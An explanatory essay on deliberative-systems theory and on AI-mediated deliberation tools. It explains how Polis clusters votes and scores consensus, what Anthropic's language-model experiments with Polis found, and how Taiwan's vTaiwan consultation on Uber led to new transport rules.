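# AI-Mediated Deliberation Tools in Deliberative Systems

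## What a deliberative system is and how it fails

AI-mediated deliberation tools are computer programs that take in many people's views on a public question and return a text or result meant to represent the group. Some governments use them when they prepare laws or work through public comments. The tools become part of what political theorists call a deliberative system, the connected set of forums, institutions and everyday talk through which a society argues about and settles public questions. This system includes parliaments, courts, newspapers, campaign groups and conversations at bus stops. Whether a new tool does good or harm depends largely on how it affects the rest of the system.

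The idea of a deliberative system comes from deliberative democracy, a school of thought about what makes political decisions legitimate. Deliberative democrats think that winning a vote among citizens or their representatives is not enough to make a law legitimate. According to Owen and Smith's *Deliberation, Democracy and the Systemic Turn*, the core of the deliberative ideal is that the legitimacy of laws and institutions rests on free and equal citizens justifying them to one another. Deliberation here means exchanging reasons with people one treats as equals, with the aim of reaching a shared practical judgement. Threats and bargaining can also settle political questions, but they don't justify the outcome to the people who lost.

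### From the single forum to the whole system

The first deliberative democrats worked on the ideal of deliberation. Researchers then studied it in practice, mostly in places small enough to observe: legislatures, constitutional courts, and mini-publics, which are forums of randomly selected citizens who study an issue and report their conclusions. Researchers learned a good deal about the conditions under which people reason well together, but much less about how one forum affects another or what happens to a mini-public's report after the forum ends.

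The political theorist Jane Mansbridge had already proposed a larger unit of analysis in a 1999 essay on everyday talk. She argued that such talk, including discussion in feminist groups and the ordinary conversations in which people work out what to demand of politics, belongs to the same system as parliamentary debate. Under her revised standard, a particular exchange may lack mutual respect, consistency or open-mindedness, so long as the system as a whole reflects those goods. The German philosopher Jürgen Habermas had earlier described a similar arrangement, in which opinions form in an informal public sphere, formal institutions make decisions, and channels connect the two.

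In 2012 Mansbridge and seven co-authors tried to combine these strands in "A systemic approach to deliberative democracy", the opening essay of the book *Deliberative Systems*. They start from the claim that no single forum, however well designed, could deliberate enough to legitimate most of a democracy's decisions. They define a system as a set of "distinguishable, differentiated, but to some degree interdependent parts" that form a complex whole, often with a division of labour. Differentiation means that some parts do work that others cannot do as well. Interdependence means that a change in one part changes some others. Such a system is deliberative if it handles political conflict through talk, which includes arguing, demonstrating, expressing oneself and persuading. A hundred town meetings with no connection to each other or to anything else would not meet this definition because they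 are not interdependent, nor would an army's chain of command, because it does not work through argument. Dean et al. (2019) write that the systems approach predominates within deliberative democracy.

A node is any part of a deliberative system where people exchange views, combine them or pass them on, such as a parliament, a newspaper or a piece of software. The most widely used account of how the parts fit together comes from the political theorist John Dryzek. In *Global Democratization*, he sketched the elements of a deliberative system for world politics, which has no single state at its centre, and applied them to financial and environmental issues. The fullest version of the list, as Owen and Smith give it, has seven components, which a small example can illustrate.

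Suppose a lorry nearly hits a child outside a village school. Two parents talk about it at the gate, a conversation in the *private sphere*. One of them writes to the local paper, a residents' group starts a petition, and a haulage firm replies that a lower speed limit would add an hour to its rounds. The argument has entered *public space*, Dryzek's term for where opinions form openly. A member of parliament then brings the petition to a committee hearing. This is *transmission*, the passage of views and reasons from public space to *empowered space*, where politicians and officials make binding decisions. The legislature debates the matter and passes a law on speeds near schools. *Accountability* means that ministers must then defend the law to the same parents and hauliers, who can vote against them. The system has *decisiveness* if the law holds up against other political forces, such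 as a haulage lobby that wants the police to ignore it. If somebody later asks why the committee heard four hauliers and one parent, and the committee changes its rules on witnesses, that is *meta-deliberation*, or argument about the system's own deliberative qualities.

The example so far is linear, which makes politics look tidier than it is. In *Modelling Deliberative Systems*, Tanasoca criticizes theorists for listing these elements without saying much about how they should work together, and distinguishes a linear model from a looping one. The example becomes a loop when the new limit takes effect and the parents at the gate start talking about it.

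The 2012 essay gives a deliberative system three functions. The epistemic function is to produce opinions and decisions based on good information and serious consideration of the relevant reasons. The ethical function is to promote mutual respect among citizens, as participants in governing rather than passive subjects. The democratic function is to include everyone with a stake in the matter on equal terms. The village could do well on one function and badly on another. It might commission an excellent traffic study while parents and drivers insult each other, or hold civil meetings that the families on the new estate never hear about.

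### Five failures

The parts of a deliberative system do different jobs, so one part can work badly without the whole system failing. A bad-tempered protest, for example, may bring in people whom the polite hearings left out. Most of the failures that Mansbridge and her co-authors name therefore concern relations between parts, especially what they call coupling. Hendricks, in *‘Coupling’*, explains the term as the connections and relationships between different democratic institutions and practices.

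**Tight coupling** links parts so closely that an error in one spreads to the others and none can correct it. Suppose the police enter the wrong road in their spreadsheet of the village's accidents. The council bases its plan on the spreadsheet, the newspaper reports the plan, and a road-safety charity cites the newspaper. A resident who doubts the location will then find that all four agree on it.

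**Decoupling** is the opposite fault, in which links are so weak that good reasons found in one part never reach the others. A group of residents might spend three weekends on the school road and discover that parked cars cause most of the near misses, then write a report that nobody on the council opens. According to Hendricks, studies show that most mini-publics lack a connection to the relevant decision-makers.

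**Institutional domination** occurs when one institution controls the rest. A governing party has this kind of power if it appoints the judges, licenses the broadcasters and picks the witnesses for public hearings. Domination is power over others that they cannot check, whether or not its holder uses it. The party can therefore influence news coverage without contacting a newsroom, because editors know that it controls licence renewals. A later handbook chapter, also titled *Deliberative Systems*, singles out control of the agenda. A party that can keep speed limits off the agenda doesn't have to win an argument about them.

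**Social domination** comes from wealth or standing outside the institutions. If the family that owns the haulage firm also owns the newspaper, funds the residents' group and employs a third of the village, its interest will prevail in every forum even if each one follows its own rules. This makes social domination harder to fix by redesigning any one forum.

**Entrenched partisanship** is a division by party, religion, ethnicity or anything else that makes people unwilling to listen or change their minds, even though the channels of communication remain open. Each camp dismisses the accident figures because the other camp quoted them. *Justification Crisis* (Milstein, 2021) uses Britain's vote to leave the European Union and the rise of Donald Trump to argue that deliberative systems can break down altogether, a possibility that systemic theorists had left largely unexplored.

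### Why the links should be loose

The ideal lies between tight coupling and decoupling. The newspaper can correct the council only if the council learns what the newspaper found and the newspaper found it independently of the council.

Multiple checks catch more false claims when they are independent. Suppose three offices check a claim, and each misses one false claim in five. If they work independently, a false claim gets past all three once in 125 times (0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.008). If all three rely on the same spreadsheet, it gets past them once in five times, and the two extra offices add only an appearance of agreement. Real institutions fall somewhere in between, because journalists and officials read each other. Decoupling also wastes checking, because when one office catches a mistake, the others never find out.

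Neblo and White (2018), in *Politics in Translation*, give four conditions for the parts of a deliberative system to take up each other's work. People at one site must know what another site is doing (awareness). They must also be able to understand its output (translatability), engage with it rather than reject it out of hand (receptivity), and act on it (flexibility). Neblo and White place the ideal level of receptivity and flexibility between extremes, since a legislature that took up every submission would be about as useful as one that took up none. They also value redundancy, meaning several sites that serve similar purposes, because others are then more likely to know of at least one. Redundancy should also help with correction, but only if the duplicate sites do not share their sources.

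New South Wales has tried a link of roughly the right strength. In 2012 the Public Accounts Committee of the state parliament held an inquiry into energy and commissioned the newDemocracy foundation to run two citizens' juries, one in Sydney and one in the rural centre of Tamworth. The 54 randomly selected jurors met four or five times over ten weeks. Each jury wrote its own report, and the committee considered both while preparing its report to Parliament, but kept its own judgement. Hendricks gives much of the credit to the committee's chair, who started the process and encouraged other members to meet the jurors, and she thinks a procedural link alone is not enough.

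The German-speaking Community of Belgium has gone further, with a randomly selected assembly that works with parliament permanently. Parliament must by law consider the assembly's recommendations and justify any rejection. *What about elite manipulation in deliberative mini-publics* examines how exposed this assembly is to capture by elites, and chooses it partly because it is "more tightly coupled to power" than other mini-publics. "Tightly" here refers to closeness to decision-makers, and the coupling is still loose in the 2012 sense because parliament can reject recommendations if it gives reasons.

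Some reformers would let mini-publics make decisions themselves. Lafont (2017), in *Can Democracy be Deliberative and Participatory?*, argues that this would diminish the democratic legitimacy of the political system as a whole. A forum that deliberates well internally can still harm the wider system because of the role it plays there.

### A deliberative system with no citizens deliberating

All this assumes that judging the whole is a sound way to judge a democracy, which Owen and Smith doubt. They criticize, among others, the political theorist Robert Goodin, who proposed that the virtues of good deliberation can appear one after another at different stages: the party caucus, the parliamentary debate, the election campaign and the bargaining after the election. The sequence has all of the virtues even though no single stage does. But politicians do all the deliberating in this sequence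 and citizens only vote, so a system could count as deliberative even if no citizen in it ever deliberated. Goodin himself called the model "deliberative Schumpeterianism", after Joseph Schumpeter, the economist who described democracy as a competition between elites for votes.

Owen and Smith think this would matter even if the decisions were just as sensitive to everybody's reasons. They argue that a deliberative democracy is stable partly because citizens can see themselves as equals who reason with one another and take up each other's standpoints. They add that reasoning together creates shared reasons that nobody had beforehand. They call the result of real joint deliberation "we, together" and the result of Goodin's distributed kind "we, all", and compare the difference to Rousseau's distinction between the general will, which aims at the common good, and the will of all, which is a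 sum of private wills. In the village, a survey of parents and hauliers would find one group for the lower limit and one against. If the two groups met, somebody might notice that the lorries could come after nine o'clock.

Owen and Smith also object that a gain elsewhere in the system does not make up for wronging people. Dryzek had discussed Pauline Hanson, an Australian populist politician who was not averse to racial stereotyping. He suggested that her activities made the country more deliberative in one respect, because viewpoints that had been marginal or taken for granted became explicit enough to argue with. Owen and Smith answer that racist rhetoric wrongs the people it targets by undermining their standing as equals. A system's total capacity for deliberation can rise while the distribution of that capacity gets worse. John Rawls made the same kind of objection to utilitarianism,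 which in his view ignored the distinction between persons.

Systemic theorists have some answers. John Parkinson, who also writes about deliberation in sequences, allows each part to be imperfect but holds that it would be a "strange deliberative system indeed" if none of the parts met deliberative standards. This rules out Goodin's version, but it doesn't settle how many parts must meet them, or which. Dennis Thompson holds that a practice need not be deliberative, but that people must at some point justify it through deliberation. Citizens don't exchange reasons in a secret ballot, for instance, but they can exchange reasons about whether to have one. Dryzek takes up this idea but concedes that deep public argument about the character of the system is rare and mostly comes with constitutional crises. Ordinary practices may therefore go a very long time without being justified this way.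 Mansbridge and her co-authors warned that without proper criteria everything can look like a contribution to the system, and they wanted people to judge the parts as well as the whole. They offered criteria for doing so, which Owen and Smith find too weak.

Owen and Smith prefer to begin with citizens' capacity and disposition to take a "deliberative stance", which means treating others as equals who exchange reasons as if to reach a shared judgement. Thompson pointed out to them that this has the reverse problem, since citizens throughout a country could deliberate well while the people in power ignored them. Owen and Smith accept that their account has to tie citizens' deliberation to decision-making. Dryzek (2017), in *The Forum, The System, and the Polity*, also asks theorists to consider all three levels together, because forums make sense only when linked in a system, and both exist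 within a polity that has its own integrating norms. The two sides have moved closer to agreeing that citizens have to reason with one another somewhere in the system and that their conclusions have to reach somebody who decides.

### Links that change what they carry

Mendonça, Veloso and colleagues argue in *Deliberative ecologies* that anyone who takes an argument from one setting to another has to reconstruct it, because the features of each setting help to make up what people say there. They call this translation, and reject the idea of transmission, in which an argument travels from a public meeting to parliament unchanged. In the village, a mother's account of the near miss might become "one reported incident" in a committee paper and a distance in metres from the school gate in a bill. Each version is usable in its own setting, but some of her reason is lost at each step.

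Scholars often test for transmission by checking whether arguments from one arena appear in another, as Hayley Stevenson and Dryzek did when they compared the climate discourses in documents from four organised spaces and events. Such a match shows that a theme reached the second arena, but it is weaker evidence that the reasoning behind the theme did too.

More forums do not always mean more inclusion. Mendonça and colleagues describe how mining companies' applications for environmental licences pass through so many phases and venues that the affected population and environmentalists struggle to follow the discussion or grasp a project's full impact. Some actors may multiply forums to make the process hard to follow. A diagram of nodes and links would still show such a process as well connected.

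Mendonça and colleagues conclude that theorists should replace the idea of a system with that of a "deliberative ecology", a changing web of relations in which no part has a fixed function. They would also stop treating the failures as diseases, since a disturbance can sometimes open the way to a more equal politics. They are right about translation, but it is less clear that accepting it means abandoning systems. Neblo and White keep the systemic framework and put translation at its centre. They compare the danger to the game of telephone, in which a message gets distorted even when every player tries to repeat it faithfully. They also point out that every link faces a tension, because an output must be simple to travel easily but specific to resist misreading. Theorists can still use the word "transmission" if they ask each time how the content changed along the way.

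### New nodes

Polis, a program that the organisers of Taiwan's vTaiwan process have used, is a new kind of node. Participants vote on short statements that other participants wrote, and the program shows which statements find support across groups with different opinions. A language-model mediator is another new kind of node. It receives people's written views and drafts a short group statement that the members can jointly endorse.

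Three questions apply to any such tool: which of the three functions it serves, which links it creates, and which of the five failures it makes more or less likely. A tool can help in one respect and do harm in another. A program that lets fifty thousand people contribute may serve the democratic function well, but if those people never encounter one another's reasons, it will still yield "we, all" rather than "we, together". Software that gets public comments to a minister reduces decoupling, but if every ministry buys the same software, tight coupling becomes the concern.

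Judgments of a tool's success also depend on whether one measures uptake or influence. Uptake is how much people and institutions use the tool, while influence is a change in a decision that someone can trace to the tool's output. Many writers on mini-publics blur the two by saying "uptake" when they mean that a government accepted recommendations. Uptake is fairly easy to count in users, comments or consultations. Showing influence requires some idea of what the decision would have been without the tool, and few governments record that. The same difficulty applies to older forums. The committee in New South Wales considered both of its juries' reports, which counts as uptake, but showing influence would require finding a recommendation that the committee would not have made without them.

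## How Polis finds agreement in votes on short statements

Polis is an online survey in which participants write most of the questions. An organiser, whom researchers call the convener, posts a topic and sends out a link. Participants see short statements one at a time and click agree, disagree or pass. They can add statements of up to 140 characters for others to vote on, but they can't reply to anyone. The Computational Democracy Project, the American non-profit that maintains the program, says on its page *Polis* that one conversation can include hundreds of thousands of people.

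*Computing consensus* (Connor, 2026) records two reasons that Colin Megill, a co-founder of Polis, has given for leaving out replies. In a 2022 interview, he said that most people on social media read without writing, and that clicking takes so little effort that nearly everyone can take part. In a 2016 blog post, he said that removing replies "gets you a matrix", which is a table with a row for each participant and a column for each statement. A computer can analyse this table without understanding the statements.

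### From votes to opinion groups

Small, Bjorkegren and colleagues (2021) describe the calculations in *Polis*. The program records votes in a table, with +1 for agree, −1 for disagree and 0 for pass. Most of the table stays empty, because a large conversation can have thousands of statements and most people vote on fewer than 100. The program fills each gap with the average vote on that statement. If 70 people agreed and 30 disagreed, everyone who never saw the statement gets a 0.4. The program drops people who voted on fewer than seven statements, because their rows would be almost entirely averages and would pile up in the middle of the results.

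Polis next turns the table into a two-dimensional map. If there were only two statements, each could have its own axis and every participant could be plotted on paper, but a hundred statements need a hundred axes. Principal component analysis reduces these to two while preserving as much of the spread between people as possible. People who voted alike end up close together. Those with few votes still end up nearer the centre, so the program multiplies each person's distance from it by √(C/Cₚ), where C is the number of statements and Cₚ is the number that the person voted on. For someone who voted on 50 of 200 statements, this doubles the distance.

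A two-dimensional map can leave out much of the variation in votes. In a conversation about Uber that formed part of Taiwan's vTaiwan process, the main axis separated Uber's supporters from its opponents and accounted for 22% of the variation. The other axis, which seemed to reflect attitudes to regulation, accounted for 6.2%, so the map left out more than 70%. Grossi (2026), in *Computational Challenges in Scaling Democratic Deliberation*, also notes that principal component analysis was not designed for yes-or-no data like these votes.

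The program then uses k-means clustering to sort participants into opinion groups by their positions on the map. It places a chosen number of centre points, assigns each participant to the nearest one, moves each centre to the average position of its members, and repeats the last two steps. It tries two, three, four and five groups and picks the number that best keeps people close to their own group and far from the others. The display changes only after a new number of groups has come out best four times in a row. Because the groups are based on the map, a disagreement that hardly shows there will rarely produce its own group.

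Finally, the program ranks the statements by how distinctive they are of each group. It estimates how likely the group's members are to agree with a statement and divides that by the same estimate for everyone else. Uber's opponents stood out for their worries about safety and unfair competition, and its supporters for preferring the service to taxis.

### Scoring agreement across groups

The same estimates produce the group-informed consensus score, which Small and colleagues called "group-aware" in 2021. For each group, the program takes

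(agrees + 1) / (votes + 2)

and multiplies the results across all groups. The added 1 and 2 set the estimate at one half when nobody has voted, and stop a single vote from counting as unanimity. Passes count as votes, so a pass lowers the score as much as a disagreement does.

Suppose the village from the previous section runs a Polis conversation about the school road. The program finds a group of 80, mostly parents, and a group of 20, mostly people who work in haulage. Everybody votes on statement X, which would ban lorries from the road, and statement Y, which would allow them after nine o'clock.

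| Statement | Agree in group of 80 | Agree in group of 20 | Agree overall | Calculation | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 72 | 4 | 76% | 73/82 × 5/22 | 0.20 |
| Y | 52 | 14 | 66% | 53/82 × 15/22 | 0.44 |

A simple count would put X first, but Polis puts Y first because it multiplies the groups' estimates, so a low estimate in any group lowers the product, however large the other groups are. Small and colleagues present this as a protection against the tyranny of the majority. The method also gives each haulier much more weight than each parent, since one more agreement raises the hauliers' estimate by 1/22 and the parents' by only 1/82.

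The score can rank statements within one conversation, but it is a poor measure of how much agreement there is. If estimated agreement is 80% in every group, the score is 0.64 with two groups and 0.33 with five. A new statement in the village would score 0.25 (½ × ½) before anyone had voted on it, which is higher than the score for the ban that 76 people support. Readers therefore need to see the vote counts alongside the ranking.

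### Where human choices enter

The convener first chooses the question. Small and colleagues advise against narrow or leading questions, such as "Should we ban all guns?", because the answers vary too little to make a useful map. Asking "What should change on the school road?" instead of "Should the limit be 20?" leaves room for the nine o'clock idea.

The convener also writes seed statements so that the first participants have something to vote on. *It Takes Three to Converse* (Gelauff, 2026) analysed 119 Polis conversations with nearly seven million votes in total, and found that conveners wrote a median of 23 seeds. In the median conversation, seeds made up about 18% of the final set of statements. In 61% of conversations, the convener added more statements after voting had begun. Seeds matter because around 90% of participants vote without writing any statements.

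Moderators can remove a large share of the statements participants submit. In the Uber conversation, about 100 people wrote nearly 200 statements, and 98 remained after moderators took out those they found unclear, irrelevant or repetitive. Across the conversations that Gelauff could classify, moderators rejected about 45% of the 37,366 statements submitted, though a few very large conversations push this figure up. Participants get no notice of a rejection in any of the conversations. Polis's developers have seen moderators remove reasonable statements that challenged the premise of the question. By 2023 the developers had changed their advice and wanted moderators to remove only abusive content.

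The software decides which statement each person sees next. It draws at random, but gives each statement a weight of

[P(agree) × (1 − P(pass)) × (1 + E) × (1 + 2^(3 − N/5))]²

Here P(agree) and P(pass) are estimates across all participants, and N is the number of votes so far. E is how far from the centre of the map a person would be if they agreed with this statement and voted on nothing else, so statements that help to separate the groups come up more often. The last factor makes new statements come up more often too, starting at 9 and falling to 3 after ten votes.

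The formula strongly favours statements that voters agree with. Gelauff calculates that after ten votes, a statement everybody liked gets 121 times the weight of one with the same E that everybody rejected. After thirty votes, it gets 961 times the weight. An idea that the first few voters dislike may rarely appear again.

The Computational Democracy Project's *FAQ* says that participants could in principle split evenly on every statement, but that this "never seems to" happen. In Gelauff's data, 82% of statements with at least ten outside votes got more agreement than disagreement. Some of this agreement may be real common ground, and some may come from the formula. A bug made the weights roughly equal between March 2025 and July 2026, so Gelauff proposes comparing conversations from those months with others, which could help to separate the two. This comparison has not yet been run.

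The developers also chose the limit on the number of groups. The program starts from two groups, so it is not built to find that the participants form a single one. It reported exactly two in 85 of the 114 conversations for which Gelauff had a figure. It also starts each recalculation from the previous result, so the groups depend partly on the order in which votes arrived. When Gelauff regrouped the final votes from scratch, the number of groups changed in 42 of 112 conversations, usually increasing. Gelauff does not claim that the new numbers are more correct.

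A different grouping changes the consensus scores even if every vote stays the same. Suppose the program had split the village's group of 80 into two groups of 40, and that all 40 people in one but only 12 in the other supported Y. Y's score would fall from 0.44 to 0.21. X, with 36 supporters in each half, would score 0.18, so Y's large lead would nearly disappear.

### Where the method breaks

Participants in Polis are usually whoever follows the link. In 2018, about 2,000 of the 65,000 residents of Bowling Green, Kentucky, joined a conversation about improving the area. That was a high turnout for this kind of exercise, but only 3% of residents. The consensus score limits the harm from uneven turnout, because a group that doubles in size doesn't double its weight, but it can't correct for a group that doesn't take part at all. If no hauliers join the village's conversation, for example,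 the lorry ban could come out as the consensus.

Fake participants are a related problem. Conveners can require people to log in, but the basic version of Polis recognises people by a browser cookie, and Gelauff notes that someone who clears it may count as several people. One person could pose as twenty participants and cast seven votes as each. If the program put those fake participants in a group of their own, they could block any statement they voted against, through the same feature that protects real minorities.

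Missing votes are a problem even when everyone votes honestly. Early participants don't see later statements unless they return, and only about 8.5% are known to do so. The median participant answered 15% of the available statements where there were many, and 93% where there were few. The program fills in missing votes as if they were missing at random, although the routing formula partly determines which ones are missing. Small and colleagues called their own correction for missing votes "somewhat ad hoc".

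Participants also vote quickly. In Gelauff's data, the median participant cast 28 votes in a first visit of about four minutes. *AI-Enhanced Deliberative Democracy and the Future of the Collective Will* (2025) describes Polis as a "minimally reflective process". That seems fair for the voting itself, though a convener can arrange discussion before or after.

Bland statements can also rank highly, because the score measures only how widely people agree with a statement, not how much it would settle or how strongly anyone feels. Connor argues that Polis produces "illusions of consensus" because it finds patterns in votes on isolated statements, while real public opinion forms through argument between people. She describes a Dutch civic association that gave up on Polis after one trial. Its leader, Rogier de la Rive Box, could see no substantive connection between the statements Polis identified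 as consensus.

The Uber conversation gives some support to both sides. Nearly everyone agreed that Uber drivers should have liability insurance, which is specific enough to put into a law. But agreement also depended on wording. Uber's opponents rejected a statement that taxi drivers had bad manners, yet accepted that taxi services could improve. Votes alone can't show whether the milder wording uncovered something both groups believed or was just vague enough for each to read in its own way. Some evidence also suggests that participants would prefer another method. Gelauff cites a randomised trial by Venkat (2024) in which people felt better represented by a summary from a voting-theory algorithm than by the one from Polis.

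Repeated statements can also distort the map. Thirty versions of one complaint take up thirty columns of the table, so that complaint has a disproportionate effect on which participants appear close together. Polis's developers warn that people could exploit this to entrench a divisive issue and crowd out new ideas.

### What language models add

A Polis report stays close to the raw votes, and turning it into something a mayor can use takes dozens of hours of skilled work. The Computational Democracy Project and the AI company Anthropic tested whether Anthropic's language model, Claude, could do some of this work. *Opportunities and Risks of LLMs for Scalable Deliberation with Polis* (Small, Vendrov and colleagues, 2023) reports the results, which are mostly based on the Bowling Green data.

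Claude sorted the statements into sensible topics and summarised the votes. Its early summaries, built up from small batches of statements, were vague. In one, a group "mostly disagreed with comments related to the opioid crisis", with no mention of what the group thought should happen. A later version of Claude could read the whole conversation at once and described the groups' positions much more clearly. The team judged the summaries against its own reading of the data and did not run a blind comparison.

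In the vote prediction experiment, the team gave a language model a participant's earlier votes and had it predict how likely that person was to agree with another statement. The predicted probabilities were close to the actual rates of agreement. For example, people agreed about 90% of the time when the predicted chance was 90%. Predictions this accurate could fill the gaps in the table better than averages do.

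Claude also drafted possible consensus statements, one of which included the line "we all want a safe, supportive and thriving community". Nobody voted on the drafts, so their level of support is unknown. Few people would disagree with that line, but it would be hard for a council to act on. Connor's complaint about generic agreement applies more strongly to this line than to the insurance rule in Taiwan, which participants proposed themselves.

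The developers warned that models can invent details in a summary or emphasise points according to a political leaning. When the team had Claude vote on the Bowling Green statements, its votes were significantly closer to those of the more progressive group. Vote predictions may misrepresent people with unusual combinations of opinions. Statements drafted by models raise the question of how much machine influence is acceptable in a process meant to find out what people think. Small and colleagues were most worried that officials would replace participants with simulations. They said this would be "catastrophic" and rejected it on ethical and practical grounds.

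Their main safeguard is to show participants machine-written text and let them vote on it. This works well for summaries and drafted statements because people can reject bad ones. It helps less with predicted votes, because participants would have to check hundreds of guesses about themselves, and the purpose of predicting votes is to spare them that work.

Connor, writing in 2026 from public material after the developers did not reply to her, still describes language models as an experiment that Polis does not currently use. The Computational Democracy Project's 2026 site lists Polis 2.0, a Pro edition and a self-hosted edition, and anyone can copy and change the code. The Digital Public Goods Alliance's *Pol.is* lists the software as a verified digital public good, last evaluated in January 2026. Governments and civic groups have made their own versions, including one at Britain's Department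 for Education. Finland's Voxit and a platform called Agora now calculate their opinion groups with separate code, so results that look like Polis may come from different methods.

### What kind of node Polis is

Of the three functions of a deliberative system, Polis serves the democratic one best. It lets thousands of people take part for a few minutes each and raise points that the convener hadn't thought of. The epistemic gain is smaller. Officials learn which positions people hold and how those positions combine, but a 140-character statement has little room for reasons, and nobody has to answer an objection. As for the ethical function, leaving out replies prevents insults, but it also prevents people from justifying themselves to one another. In Owen and Smith's terms, the result is "we, all". Participants do read one another's statements, and they may see a live map of the groups,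 which the developers hoped would build understanding. In 2021 the developers acknowledged that no study had yet measured how the map affects behaviour.

Polis conveys views from public space to whoever commissioned the conversation. In *HABERMOLT*, Low, Duys and colleagues (2026) contrast its descriptive picture of disagreement with tools that aim at a single position a group can act on. Polis preserves participants' own wording, which is rare in consultations, but mostly leaves out their reasons. Someone still has to interpret the opinion map.

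Polis makes it easier to see past entrenched partisanship, because a statement can't reach the top of the ranking on one camp's votes alone. It reduces decoupling only if someone with power reads the results. Its best protection against tight coupling is that other people can check the results. When a convener publishes the data, anyone can download the anonymous votes, including those on statements that moderators later removed. A newspaper that doubted the council's account of the school road could regroup the participants and recalculate every score, much as Gelauff did. It would not recover the council's exact groups, because the published files leave out the earlier calculations that produced them. The files also rarely record when moderators acted or what each participant saw, so the newspaper could check the arithmetic more easily than how the convener ran the conversation.

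## What vTaiwan changed in Taiwan's law-making

vTaiwan is a consultation process in which Taiwanese volunteers, officials and interested parties work on a proposed rule together, first online and then face to face. According to the Computational Democracy Project's *vTaiwan*, it was the first national-scale use of Polis. Its record shows how much has to happen between a map of opinions and a law.

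On 18 March 2014, students and civic groups occupied Taiwan's parliament to stop a trade agreement with China, which they thought the government was pushing through without proper scrutiny. The occupation, which became known as the Sunflower Movement, lasted 24 days. *The Missing Half of Open Government* (Berman, Lin and Griffin, 2025) describes the role of g0v (pronounced "gov zero"), a community of volunteer programmers and activists. One of its members, Audrey Tang, connected the occupied chamber to the internet and broadcast the discussions inside. Tang later became Taiwan's digital minister.

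That December a government minister, Jaclyn Tsai, asked volunteers at a g0v hackathon to build a platform where the whole nation could discuss policy. They built vTaiwan. MIT Technology Review's *The simple but ingenious system Taiwan uses to crowdsource its laws* (2018) reports that volunteers still ran it three years later. The Computational Democracy Project describes a process run by a government unit, in which ministry staff have to take part. That description seems to confuse vTaiwan, in which nobody in government had to take part, with a network of officials that Tang set up later.

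### Four stages, one of them Polis

Participedia's *vTaiwan* (2021), an entry in a public database of participation methods, divides the process into four stages.

In the *proposal* stage, people brought issues to a weekly Wednesday meeting. An issue went forward only if the relevant government body and vTaiwan's facilitators both took it on.

The *opinion* stage lasted about a month. Volunteers published background documents, and staff at a government-affiliated legal institute rewrote the jargon. People with a stake in the issue received questionnaires about what they knew about it and whom else to invite. Participants also voted in Polis, and they could ask the ministry questions on a forum and expect an answer within a week.

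In the *reflection* stage, organisers decided whether to collect opinions for another month. If they decided not to, a facilitator met the officials to agree an agenda, which was shaped by the statements that had united or divided people in Polis. The facilitator then chaired a livestreamed meeting of experts and interested parties, and viewers could send in questions.

In the *legislation* stage, participants and officials turned any rough consensus into a guideline, a ministry rule or a bill.

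Polis therefore helped to set the agenda for a meeting, and people did nearly all the work of getting the result to a ministry. In a January 2020 interview published on the transcript site archive.tw, Tang said a minister's role was to make sure that the right officials showed up. Tang also said that vTaiwan deliberately left developing and passing a law to others later in the process, because its organisers did not want to compete with elected representatives for legitimacy.

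Participedia says the last stage of vTaiwan requires the government to accept the results or explain why not. MIT Technology Review found no such requirement, and Tang's interview supports the magazine, since Tang said a bill to make the Cabinet respond had failed to pass.

### The Uber conversation

Uber entered Taiwan in 2013. It registered as a data-services company but carried passengers in private cars, and the transport ministry repeatedly fined it. By 2015 taxi drivers fiercely opposed it, and vTaiwan took up the dispute.

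The Polis conversation ran from mid-July to mid-August 2015. *Sorting a Public*, an independent study by Moats and Tseng based on day-by-day data, counts 1,737 participants, 47,539 votes and 196 statements. Other accounts give different totals. Bertelsmann Stiftung's *The Join platform & vTaiwan*, for example, reports more than 4,500 participants and 145 statements. Moats and Tseng's figures are probably more reliable because they worked from the voting records.

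The organisers asked whether UberX, Uber's private-car service, had to follow the same laws as taxi and car-rental companies, which is close to the kind of yes-or-no question that Polis's developers advise against. The program found four opinion groups on the first official day of voting, three on the second and two on the third. Statements calling Uber better than taxis also appeared on the third day, and the conversation then drifted from how to regulate the company towards whether it was any good. Moats and Tseng can't say whether the two-group display encouraged this or the program had picked up an existing split, though they note that the split came slightly first.

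They also found that the labels "pro-Uber" and "anti-Uber" fit the participants badly. Many people in the anti-Uber group liked the cheap fares and flexible work, and many in the pro-Uber group wanted insurance and compliance with local rules. Their network graphs show only votes in favour of a statement, so they probably exaggerate this overlap a little.

The conversation ended with seven statements that nearly everyone accepted. According to MIT Technology Review, they included proposals to set up a fair regulatory regime, register private passenger vehicles and let drivers work for several fleets and platforms. The magazine reports that members of each camp began posting about shared concerns, such as safety and insurance, to try to win over the other camp.

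The timestamps that Moats and Tseng reproduce suggest that the organisers played a larger part. On 30 June, two weeks before official voting began, a moderator posted that Uber drivers should have insurance and that drivers should be able to work for different companies. Later statements, probably from participants, added insurance cover for passengers. The vote did show that both camps could accept these ideas, but the organisers had supplied at least two of them.

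Moderators also deleted four statements that attacked the government for letting an illegal business operate, possibly because they were too long. The deletions didn't exclude this kind of criticism from the discussion, because a similar but shorter statement stayed up. It said that citizens didn't need to express opinions on the matter at all, and it ended with more votes against it than any other statement.

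The consensus was also open to interpretation. vTaiwan's *uberX 載客意見徵集分析報告*, an analysis of the same votes, lists three points of agreement: support for the sharing economy, laws that keep up with technology, and safety as the first condition. A transport minister might take that list as a reason to try to make room for private drivers, but take the phrase "fair regulatory regime" as a reason to make them all get taxi licences.

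### What happened to Uber afterwards

On 27 August 2015 the organisers brought the two sides together. The transcript on archive.tw (2015) opens with a welcome to people who had previously exchanged remarks only online. According to g0v's *vTaiwan project (info) page* (2018), drafted by vTaiwan's volunteers, Uber accepted the consensus and the administration pledged to put every item into a new regulation.

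Moats and Tseng report that the ministry revised several clauses. One change let taxi companies run "diversified" services for particular kinds of customer, according to Taipei City Government's *汽車運輸業管理規則部分條文修正條文對照表*, a table of amendments to the transport rules. But the changes did not legalise private drivers, and relations with Uber soon got worse. In November 2016 the company published *致台灣總統蔡英文的公開信*, an open letter to President Tsai Ing-wen. In it, Uber complained that the ruling party wanted to raise the maximum fine from NT$150,000 to NT$25 million, and that officials had asked Apple and Google to remove the app from their stores.

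Uber suspended its service in February 2017. It then stopped working with private cars and returned on 13 April through car-rental firms, according to *調查報告*, a report by the Control Yuan, the state watchdog. In *Taiwan*, Uber's announcement of its return, Lee (2017) credits "constructive talks with transportation authorities" and the rental firms' eagerness to work with Uber.

*Navigating Ride-Sharing Regulations* (Chen, Yuan and colleagues, 2019) reports interviews with 19 drivers about the new rules. Drivers now had to pass a background check, hold a professional licence and carry commercial insurance that covered passengers. They also had to join a rental agency and pay it regular fees. Most interviewees viewed the rules more positively than negatively, because they no longer feared that the government would shut Uber down.

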